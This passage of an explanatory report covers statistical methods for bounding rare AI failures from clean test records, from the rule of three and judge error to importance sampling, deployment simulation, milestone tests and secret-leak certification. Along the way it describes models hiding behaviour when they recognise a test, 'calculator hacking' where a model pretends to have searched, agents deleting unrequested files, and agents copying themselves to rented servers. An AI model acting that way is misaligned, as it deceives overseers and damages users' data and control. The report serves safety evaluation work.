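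Suppose the assessor's 1,000 clean sessions were 25 sessions on each of 40 projects. With ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is 294 and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 1%. Kaur regards this use of the effective sample size as a rough approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from group to group. For these 40 projects, that model gives a bound of about 0.6%.

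The assessor can't estimate ρ from a clean record, because ρ describes how failures bunch together and the record contains no failures. If deletions depend entirely on the project, ρ is 1, so the assessor has in effect tested only 40 projects and the bound is 7%. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with benchmarks whose questions come from only two to ten sources. If each category has a single source, no analysis of the sample can show how much results vary from one source to another.

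*KinyaMed* (2026) gives an extreme example, an evaluation set of 17,942 rows that its makers produced by rearranging nine sentences. If every row were independent, a run with no failures would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.017%, but if the nine sentences are the real sample, the bound is 28%. The makers therefore count distinct sentences, and their software reports no result for any category that has too few. An assessor can avoid the problem by drawing a new task at random for every run.

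Some published figures leave the unit of counting unclear. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported four harmful results among 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, so readers can calculate a rate per prompt but not the rate per response. When an expert adapts each attack to the result of the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts.

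### Missed failures and false alarms

Checking millions of runs requires an automated judge. If the judge catches a share s of real failures and never raises a false alarm, it flags a run with probability sp, where p is the failure rate. If it flags none of n runs, sp is at most 3/n, so p is at most 3/(sn). A judge that misses half of all failures therefore doubles the number of runs needed, and supporting a claim that the failure rate is at most one in a million takes 6 million runs.

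Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In a batch of 100 conversations, the automated gate meant to catch failures flagged none. People who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. Someone who trusted the gate would have put the failure rate below 3%. A model judge had noticed many such problems, and in a set of 220 conversations it noted suspected bugs in 125. But the gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, so none of these notes counted as a failure. For defects that a judge never catches, s is zero and extra runs do not help.

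An assessor can measure s by giving the judge known failures, such as transcripts with a planted deletion. The rule of three applies to this check too, so a judge that catches all 59 planted failures could still be missing up to 5% of failures. The planted failures also have to resemble real ones. The UK's AI Security Institute advises testing an automated judge on the specific task before relying on it.

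Comparing the disk before and after a run can catch deletions that the judge misses. *ScopeBench* (2026), a study of agents that overstep their assignments, also combines mechanical checks with a model judge. The number of violations that the mechanical checks verify is a lower bound on the total, and it does not depend on the judge.

False alarms become a serious problem when failures are rare. If a judge wrongly flags one good session in 1,000 and the true failure rate is one in a million, a million sessions produce about 1,000 false alarms and one real failure.

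*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) corrects for both kinds of error by moving the threshold. TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of good runs that it wrongly flags. A failure rate of α then produces a flag rate of FPR + (TPR − FPR)α. The tester estimates TPR and FPR from a small set of human-labeled runs, allows for the uncertainty in those estimates and checks whether the observed flag rate is low enough.

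The paper's main illustration uses a tolerated failure rate of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, and the correction works far better for failures that common than for rare ones. If the judge flags 0.1% of runs without a failure and 50% of runs with one, a failure rate of one in a million raises the flag rate only from 0.1% to 0.10005%. Telling these two rates apart would take on the order of ten billion runs, even if the tester knew the judge's error rates exactly. Having people read every flagged run takes far less work, about 3,000 transcripts in a test of 3 million sessions. This removes the false alarms, but it can't recover failures that the judge never flagged.

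### When a clean record is evidence of absence

How strongly a clean record counts as evidence that an agent never fails depends on how likely the test was to catch the behavior. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which Burden applied to red teams that find nothing, is therefore right about some clean records and wrong about others. Compare the hypothesis that an agent fails at rate p with the hypothesis that it never fails. A clean record over n independent runs has probability (1 − p)^n under the first and 1 under the second. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds on the first hypothesis by (1 − p)^n, the chance that the test would have missed the behavior. A clean record divides the odds by ten if the test had a 90% chance of catching the behavior, but barely changes them if the chance was 0.1%.

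If someone starts with even odds between an agent that never fails and one that fails at a given rate, 1,000 clean sessions should change the probability they give to that failure rate. It should fall to about 0.004% for a rate of one in 100, 27% for one in 1,000, and 49.975% for one in a million. The saying is therefore a fair summary when the possible failure rate is one in a million, but badly wrong when it is one in 100.

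Kaur compares a failure rate with half that rate and asks how many clean runs a regulator needs to see before favoring the lower one. Suppose that approving an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that the regulator initially considers the two rates equally likely. The regulator then needs enough evidence to make the lower rate 100 times as likely as the higher one. That takes 915 clean runs when the higher rate is 1%, 92,097 when it is 0.01%, and about 9.2 million when it is one in a million.

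Kaur also finds that a run with no failures can be stronger evidence than a run with one. If the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a run of 520 prompts with no failures multiplies the odds of the lower rate by about 14. A run with one failure multiplies them by about seven, because the higher rate would produce about five failures on average. This comparison applies only to claims about rates, not to a claim that the model never fails.

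A skilled search is more likely to find rare behavior, so finding nothing can be more informative. In an example Kaur invented, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign doesn't succeed, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 results with no failures to shift the odds between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% by the same factor. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of safe models, an unsuccessful campaign would reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

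To measure how often a campaign succeeds against unsafe models, a tester has to try it on a model known to have the dangerous capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the campaign's success rate against them. Even the measured rate could make a failed campaign look like stronger evidence of safety than it is, if the model under test recognizes the evaluation and hides the behavior.

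The result of applying Bayes' rule also depends on what the observer believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer with no prior view, who treats every failure rate as equally likely. After a period without failures, this observer should expect an even chance that the next period of the same length will also be free of failures. After a thousand clean sessions, the chance that the next thousand will all be clean would therefore be about one in two, but the chance that the next million will all be clean would be only about one in 1,000.

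They then take a system that needs an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and test it for only 1,000. To accept the system after a test with no failures, the observer must have nearly accepted it beforehand. In one of their examples, the observer's confidence that it will run for a million hours rises from 45.8% to 50%. A developer's history can supply only a little of the missing confidence. If a method has succeeded on all ten products so far and the observer had no earlier view, the expected chance of success on the next product is 11/12, and even that assumes the new product resembles the old ones.

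As one solution, they suggest designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on software having such a low failure rate. British guidelines for nuclear plants did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further protection. Backups could provide it for a coding agent if the agent can't reach them. If the agent wrongly deletes files in one session in 1,000, and one restore in 1,000 fails independently of the agent, users permanently lose files in one session in a million. For each of those two rates, about 3,000 trials without a failure would let an assessor say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 1,000.

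## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a small test

By the 3/n bound, a claim of at most one failure in a million runs needs about three million runs without a failure. Researchers have proposed several ways to use fewer runs. Most collect more information from each run than whether it passed or failed, for instance by calculating how close the model came to failing. Some of these calculations require the model's weights, which an outside assessor testing a hosted model usually doesn't have.

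### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that a sampled reply to it shows the target behavior. If one query has an elicitation probability of one in a million and another has zero, both will almost certainly look harmless in a test that samples one reply to each. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, calculated these probabilities for a set of queries and used the highest ones to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

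The tester first ranks the test queries by elicitation probability. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest value is an estimate of the level that about one query in 1,000 exceeds, and the tenth highest is an estimate of the level that one in 100 exceeds. The tester has to extrapolate to estimate the level for one query in 100,000.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests a way to estimate these rare failures. Jones and colleagues convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They assume that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes that such tails usually approach. Under this assumption, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. The tester fits this straight line to the ten highest scores and extends it to find the score that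 one query in n would exceed.

A straight line in these scores has a simple consequence for the probabilities. When they are written as powers of ten, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor. In the invented example below, that factor is two thirds:

| Share of queries | Elicitation probability they exceed | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
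| 1 in 100 | 0.000001 (10^−6) | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 (10^−4) | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 (10^−2.67) | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.017 (10^−1.78) | Forecast |

A tester who sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 queries would probably have seen no harmful replies. The worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to get a harmful reply about once in 60 tries.

To test this method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From 100, 500 or 1,000 of these requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler baseline, which assumed that all the scores followed a normal distribution, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250.

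The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average (a factor of about 3,000). One unusual query can greatly change the slope of a line fitted to ten points. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are the worse errors for a safety claim because they make a model look safer than it is.

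A harmful reply can be likely overall even when a correct forecast shows that the worst query is unlikely to produce one. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%. Jones and colleagues found the same effect in their data. Using 1,000 queries, they forecast this combined risk separately, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

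Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. Multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens gives this figure in a single pass, but it leaves out every other wording of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead sampled at least 100 replies to each query and searched them for a keyword. Forecasts from these samples correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5 in 75% of cases.

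An outside assessor can do the fixed-sentence calculation only if the model's interface returns token probabilities for text the assessor supplies. Repeated sampling needs only ordinary access, but 100 replies to each of 1,000 queries adds up to 100,000 replies. Repeated sampling also can't distinguish an elicitation probability of one in a million from zero, so it works only for behaviors that some test queries bring out fairly often.

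The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. A developer can approximate the real distribution by drawing test queries from its logs or from a small trial release, while an outsider has to guess what users will ask. Neither can sample the queries of attackers who will adapt to the new model. Jones and colleagues did not test the method on queries from a shifted distribution, and their largest forecasts covered 500,000 queries. A forecast for a billion queries would depend on the linear trend continuing far beyond that range.

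### Importance sampling with a less safe model

Importance sampling estimates how often a rare failure occurs by sampling from an altered version of the model that fails often. To correct for the alteration, the tester weights each failure by the probability of the output under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

Suppose a coding agent runs a command that deletes files it wasn't asked to delete in one session in 10,000, and a less safe variant does so in 20% of sessions. If every such session is 2,000 times as likely with the variant, the tester counts each one as 1/2,000 of a failure. In 100 sessions with the variant, the tester sees about 20 deletions, which add up to 0.01 of a failure. Dividing by 100 sessions gives the original agent's rate, one in 10,000. With the original agent, the tester would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing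 at least one deletion.

The variant also has to fail in the same ways as the original. Suppose the original agent sometimes destroys files by overwriting them, and the variant rarely does:

| How the agent destroys files | Rate in the original agent | Rate in the variant | Weight of each instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete command | 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 in 10,000 | 0.0005 |
| Overwriting | 3 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 | 0.3 |

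The true rate is now four in 10,000. But there is a 90% chance that 100 sessions with the variant include no overwriting, in which case the estimate will be about one in 10,000. If one session includes it, the estimate will be about 31 in 10,000. These errors cancel out over many repetitions of the test, but a tester who runs it once will probably get an estimate about a quarter of the true rate, with no sign that it is wrong.

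Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used activation steering to make their less safe variants in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They averaged a model's internal activations over unsafe examples and over safe ones, then added the difference between the averages to the model's activations as it wrote. To keep a variant close to the original model, they could mix its token probabilities with the original's or let it write only the first part of a reply. They then searched for the combination of settings that gave the most stable estimates.

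They tried this on five open-weight models, using the harmful requests in the StrongREJECT suite. Importance sampling generally matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples had produced no harmful reply, so it can't show whether the method's estimates far below one in 10,000 are right.

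A single reply can miss harmful behavior that repeated sampling finds. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took only its most likely reply, but to 74% of them at least once in those 10,000 samples. An accurate estimate for one prompt can also be far off for a paraphrase of it. For one request, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 under the most harmful of 25 paraphrases.

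*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version of the idea that changes the model's weights instead of its activations. Angell and colleagues needed examples of the bad behavior to build their variants, and for a very rare failure there may be none. Yang and colleagues train the variant to raise a related quantity that they can calculate on every run, and penalize it for straying too far from the original model. They adjust the size of the penalty during training because the variant settles on a few easy ways to fail if the penalty is too weak, and failures remain too rare to observe if it is too strong.

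For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as counting, even including the compute used for training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, 95% of repeated estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, averaged over events rarer than one in ten million. These estimates are rough, but 128 ordinary samples would almost certainly have contained no such events.

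These events were much simpler than a safety failure. In the main tests, the event was the appearance of a particular token anywhere in an output of at most 50 tokens. The researchers chose it because they could calculate its true probability independently. The models were also small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. A coding session can run to many thousands of tokens, and its weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the two models' token probabilities differ by 1% in the same direction at each of 1,000 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000.

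Yang and colleagues also warn that the weights seen in a test cannot show that the variant covers every way of failing. For an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes data, they suggest training the variant to issue the delete command, since that failure always includes a delete command. A variant trained this way could still miss failures in which files are lost by overwriting, as in the example above.

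Both methods require the tester to alter the model and calculate the exact probability of each output under the original and altered versions. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model. For a closed model, the developer has to run the calculation or give the tester unusually deep access.

### Splitting a rare failure into more common steps

An event with a probability of one in a billion can be treated as nine successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. In multilevel splitting, the tester draws a sample of inputs, keeps the tenth that came closest to causing a failure, and makes varied copies of them. The tester repeats this with the copies until enough of them cause the failure. Multiplying the shares kept at each level gives an estimate of the failure's probability.

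This kind of estimate needs a score for how close a run came to failing. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) study cases where the model ranks a particular token as the most likely next one. Their score, taken from inside the model, is the gap between that token and the top-ranked one. They vary the model's internal activations instead of its input text because activations, unlike words, can be changed in small steps.

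They tested this on transformers with one, two and four layers, for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Earlier researchers had measured the true probabilities by running about four billion random inputs. Two older methods, which search for input text that produces the token, often found none for the rarest tokens and estimated the probability as exactly zero, which an assessor could easily mistake for evidence that the model never produces them.

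A third older method, which also works on activations, never returned zero but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and some were far too low. Their method samples from a fitted model of the activations, which fit poorly in the tails in those cases. The best method depended on how heavily the scoring penalized underestimates, and the one that overestimates may be the better choice for an audit of catastrophic risk. These methods all need access to the model's internals, and the researchers tested them only on single tokens from very small models.

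*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the score from a separate model, Llama Guard, an open-weight model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. It uses Llama Guard's internal states to measure how close a conversation is to known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). It then estimates how often jailbreaks would succeed in a population where a given share of users is adversarial. When that share was at least one in 1,000, the estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%.

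An outside assessor can run Llama Guard without the developer's help. But the method also needs conversations already labeled as failures, and the assessor has to assume what share of users are adversarial. The developer can at least look for such users in its logs.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a method that needs only prompts and responses. It turns random numbers into 40-token prompts using the vocabulary of a small open model. It then sends these prompts to the model under test, keeps the 10% with the most extreme responses, and varies their underlying numbers to get new prompts. One target behavior is running on for at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power.

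They tried it on two commercial models through an ordinary paid interface. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting ran past 20,000 tokens on an estimated 1.3% of these prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high setting did so on an estimated one in about 3,000, based on 3,700 evaluations. Direct sampling would have been expected to produce only one such response in as many evaluations.

These rates apply only to the artificial prompts. When Eshra and colleagues used a different small model to generate the prompts, the estimates for the same open-weight model changed by a factor of up to 100. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, which suggests that they bear little resemblance to ordinary requests. The researchers therefore present their figures as a common measure for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behavior occurs in deployment. They also do not claim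 that their estimates are accurate for probabilities much lower than those they could check by direct sampling.

Response length suits this method because an 8,000-token response is measurably closer to 20,000 tokens than a 500-token response is. File deletion has no such scale, since a session in which the agent nearly deleted a folder looks the same from outside as one in which it never considered doing so. An assessor could invent a score, such as the number of files the agent opened for writing, but the search would miss deletions that aren't preceded by high scores.

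### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation is meant to make the test population resemble real use, not to estimate extremely rare events. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. A model judge labels the replies, and the share with a given misbehavior becomes the forecast for the new model. After release, the developer applies the same judge to real conversations to check the forecast.

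OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series models and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts used in the main analysis before looking at the outcomes. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Realistic conversations also gave the model few signs that it was being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with nearly all of the traditional tests.

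Among the categories where both methods applied, when a misbehavior's rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The researchers had also registered in advance a comparison with the simpler forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. The simulation did not beat that forecast overall. It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the other nine.

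The largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. Most of the large errors remained, so they came more from differences between the simulated and real systems than from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect copy of the real system.

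Agents are harder to simulate because each step depends on things outside the conversation, such as files and websites. Letting an unreleased agent act on the real ones could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. In an experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, a second model therefore imitated the replies of the agent's tools. The imitation was quite convincing when this model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool replies and read-only network services. Another model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. A setup like this could show whether a coding agent would delete a user's files without putting real files at risk.

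Deployment Simulation still works by counting, so the 3/n bound applies to it. OpenAI puts the method's practical limit at behaviors that occur about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The paper suggests that future versions could use a form of importance sampling on prompts, sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling.

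Outsiders do not have OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers also tested forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts from WildChat were also right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behavior from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although that difference was not statistically significant.

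An assessor with ordinary access to a model can therefore make a rough forecast for chat. Williams and colleagues have not shown that a public dataset works for agents, and they do not know whether WildChat, which came from ChatGPT users, predicts other companies' models as well. The assessor also can't check the forecast afterwards, because that requires a sample of real conversations with the new model.

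### Tasks with several steps

Some dangerous behaviors require an agent to complete a series of steps, such as renting a server, installing software on it and copying itself there. Full successes may be too rare to observe, so evaluators divide the task into milestones and test each one separately, starting the agent in the situation it would be in at that point. If the agent fails every time, the result is called a clean sheet.

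In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked what a test with no successes implies about an agent that keeps trying. Their example came from a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, in which Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of a task's four milestones. Suppose that the chance of completing the whole task must not exceed 1%, and count each try at one milestone as an attempt. With 97.5% confidence, the test results support that limit for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only ten if the agent keeps each milestone it has passed.

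Both figures come from the same bound on the chance of passing each milestone. If the agent had an 8.8% chance of passing each one, it would fail all 40 runs 2.5% of the time. Other combinations of four probabilities would also give a 2.5% chance of failing every run, but equal probabilities give the highest chance of passing all four milestones in a row, which is 0.088^4, or about one in 16,600.

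With full resets, the agent can finish only by passing four milestones in a row. A series of 169 attempts has 166 places where a run of four could start, and each run has about a 1 in 16,600 chance of succeeding, so the chance of completing the task is at most about 1%. A more exact computer calculation raises the number of attempts that keeps this chance within 1% from 169 to 185.

If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, with any number of failures in between. At 8.8% per attempt, the chance of at least four successes is about 0.8% in ten attempts, just over 1% in 11, and more than 99.9% in 169. The same 40 failed runs are therefore compatible with an agent that almost never completes the task and with one that almost always does, depending on whether a failure erases its progress.

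An outside assessor who prepares each starting point can run the tests with ordinary access to the model. Choosing between the limits of 169 and ten requires knowing how people will deploy the agent. A coding agent that saves its work to disk keeps at least some of its progress after a failed command, so assuming full resets would be optimistic. With checkpoints at only some of the milestones, the limit falls between 169 and ten.

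The calculation also depends on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that the success rates measured from prepared starting points are at least as high as the agent's chances in deployment, whatever has happened earlier in the task. The clean test result does not check this assumption. An agent that reached the third milestone on its own may have notes, passwords or a working method that the version prepared by the evaluators did not have. The model also leaves out the possibility that the agent learns from its failures or finds a route that skips a milestone.

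The assumption can also hold on average and still give a wrong estimate. Suppose that in 8.8% of deployments the agent has a tool that gets it through every milestone, and in the rest it always fails. Separate tests, each in a new deployment, would show a success rate of 8.8% at every milestone, as in the calculation above. But the agent would complete the whole task in 8.8% of deployments, after only four attempts in each. The paper cites Højmark and colleagues (2024), who found that estimates built from milestones can understate how often agents complete the full task.

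## Untried prompts and tests unlike real use

Even if a behavior is absent from enough test runs to make sampling error negligible, the results can mislead about real use. Users may send prompts unlike any that the testers sent, or draw out abilities that the testers did not. The model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test.

### The difficulty of certifying that no prompt leaks a secret

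Suppose a company gives a model a password and tells the model never to reveal it. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) compares the work needed to check that one prompt leaks the password with the work needed to certify that no permitted prompt does. The paper uses complexity theory, which classifies problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with their size.

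The analysis assumes the tester has a complete description of the model, a limit on prompt length and a program that checks whether a reply contains the secret. It treats the model's random choices as a string of random bits supplied along with the prompt.

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does this prompt, with these random bits, leak the secret? | Polynomial time |
| Does any prompt leak it? | NP-complete |
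| Does no prompt leak it, if the model makes no random choices? | co-NP-complete |
| Is the leak probability of every prompt at most a stated level, such as 1%? | co-NP^PP-complete |

A method runs in polynomial time if its work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which computer scientists usually count as fast. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does any prompt leak?" belongs to NP because a leaking prompt and its random bits serve as that proof. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for any one would give a fast method for all of them.

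The class co-NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has a short, quickly checkable proof. "Is this model free of leaks?" is in co-NP because a leaking prompt proves that the answer is no. It is also co-NP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any question in the class. Short, quickly checkable certificates therefore can't exist for every leak-free model unless NP and co-NP are the same class. Most computer scientists doubt that they are, but nobody has disproved it.

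The proof takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and builds a model that treats its prompt as a list of values for them. The model prints the secret only if those values make the formula true, so some prompt makes it leak exactly when the formula has a solution. Deciding whether such formulas have solutions is a standard NP-complete problem, so a fast way to tell whether any given model leaks would also solve that problem quickly.

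Certifying a limit on leak probability is harder still, as far as anyone knows. One leak does not refute the limit, because the limit is a claim about a rate. To compare a prompt's leak probability with the limit exactly, the tester has to count the possible bit strings that produce a leak. PP is the class of questions about whether more than half of such strings give a particular result. A problem is in co-NP^PP if it would be in co-NP for a checker that could answer any PP question in one step. In practice, a tester who already has a prompt that leaks well above the limit can show this by running it repeatedly. The exact count matters when the probability is very close to the limit.

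### Models that can be certified

These results concern the worst case. They imply that no fast method is likely to work for every model, but they do not show that any particular model is hard to certify. For example, a model that always prints the same harmless sentence is easy to certify, however large it is.

Feng and Stiller also identify a class of models for which certification takes polynomial time. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use attention to combine information from different tokens. In these models, each early layer combines information only from a short stretch of neighboring tokens, and a single attention head then combines the results from the whole prompt. The model must also choose between two outputs without randomness. Because each part of the prompt affects the final choice almost independently, an algorithm can find the worst prompt without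 trying them all. Certification becomes co-NP-complete again when a model has two layers that each combine information from the whole prompt. Commercial models have many such layers, so the polynomial-time result does not cover them.

A filter can provide a guarantee without any analysis of the model. If a trusted program replaces every reply that the judge would count as a leak, no prompt can produce such a reply. The guarantee doesn't cover leaks that the judge misses, such as a secret written in a code it cannot decode. Read-only permissions work similarly for a coding agent, because no prompt can make the agent delete a file if the operating system reliably refuses the command.

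### Secrets that a sample of prompts misses

To measure how much a limited search misses, Feng and Stiller trained fictitious 16-character secrets into two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and then trained the models to refuse requests for them. They tested 48 combinations of a secret and a trained model. For each, they wrote 4,096 prompts by combining eight options for each of four features, such as the user's claimed role and the answer's format. The models always output their most likely next token, so one run per prompt was enough to check all of them.

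In 30 of the 48 cases, at least one prompt leaked the secret. A tester who tried 256 random prompts out of the 4,096 would, on average, miss every leak in 41% of those 30 cases. Most of the misses come from 13 cases in which seven or fewer prompts leaked the secret. If only one prompt leaks it, the tester has to try 3,892 prompts to have a 95% chance of finding it.

The statistics are still correct. After 256 clean results, the 95% upper bound is 46 leaking prompts out of 4,096, or about 1.1%. That may be good enough for a claim about the average prompt. But an attacker needs only one leaking prompt and can keep looking, so the company with the password cares whether any prompt leaks it.

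Choosing prompts more cleverly did not solve the problem. One selection rule favored prompts with features that had appeared in earlier leaks. With 256 prompts, it typically found 28% of the leaking prompts per case, compared with an expected 6% for random selection. But it missed every leak in about 43% of cases, because it could not guide the search until a first leak had been found.

Even a complete check covers only the prompts on the list and the way the tester ran them. One secret leaked on none of the 4,096 prompts when the researchers ran them one at a time, but it leaked on one prompt when they ran them in groups of eight. An automated search that wrote its own prompts also recovered this secret. But in a comparison of 30 cases, the search failed to recover 15 secrets within 256 queries, and 10 of those leaked somewhere in the complete check.

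### From tested tasks to a whole family of tasks

Testers usually use test tasks to infer how a model will do on a larger family of tasks, such as every repair that customers might ask a coding agent to make. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) works out when this inference is possible for claims about averages and for claims about every case.

The number of runs needed to estimate averages across many settings depends on how much the settings overlap. Suppose a tester wants to estimate an agent's failure rate at each of 1,000 companies. If the companies' tasks have nothing in common, the tester can't use results from one company to estimate the rate at another, and the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of companies. If the tasks overlap, the tester can draw tasks from a shared pool and reuse each result for many companies. As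 in importance sampling, the tester weights each result by p/q, where p is how common the task is at the company and q is how common it is in the pool.

The number of shared runs needed depends on how much these weights differ from 1. For each company, the tester averages (p/q − 1)² over the pool. The χ²-radius, V, is the largest of these averages when the pool is chosen to make that largest average as small as possible. The tester then needs at most on the order of (1 + V) ln(m/δ)/ε² runs, where m is the number of companies, ε is the largest acceptable error in each estimate, and δ is the chance that any estimate is off by more than ε.

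If each company uses half of the task types in a uniform pool, equally often, every weight is either 2 or 0, and V is at most 1. Ignoring constant factors, the shared pool then needs about one five-hundredth as many runs as 1,000 separate tests. But the tester has to know each company's mix of tasks, which an outside assessor may have to guess. The result also limits the absolute error, so estimates accurate to within one percentage point can't support a claim that the failure rate is one in a million.

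Averages can't show that a model never fails on a family of inputs. Suppose the family contains every input of 40 bits, about 1.1 trillion. One program handles them all correctly, while another fails on a block of 1,001 consecutive inputs at an unknown place. A tester who runs 270 million inputs has less than a one in four chance of hitting the block, however the inputs are chosen. Until a test hits the block, the two programs give identical results. The faulty program can be very simple, because it needs only two comparisons to check whether an input lies in the block.

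Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A tester may be unable to tell a perfect circuit from one with many failures, even if the number of tests exceeds the length of the circuit's full description. They expect similar limits for neural networks but do not prove them.

For some families of functions, a handful of tests can settle a claim about every case. A parity function reports whether the number of ones at certain fixed positions in its input is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If a tester already knows that a program computes some parity function, a program that computes the wrong one has only about a one in a million chance of passing 20 random tests. This works because the program cannot be wrong on just a few inputs. The planted secrets that leaked on only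 a few of 4,096 prompts show that a large language model's failures don't always spread out this way.

### Weak elicitation and upper bounds on capability

A tester can give a model the right task and still fail to bring out its ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024) therefore argues that evaluations set lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. After a failure, the tester has no principled way to know whether more training, better tools or different prompting would have led to success.

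GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a type of memory error in software) in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. That score was far below what the model could do. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

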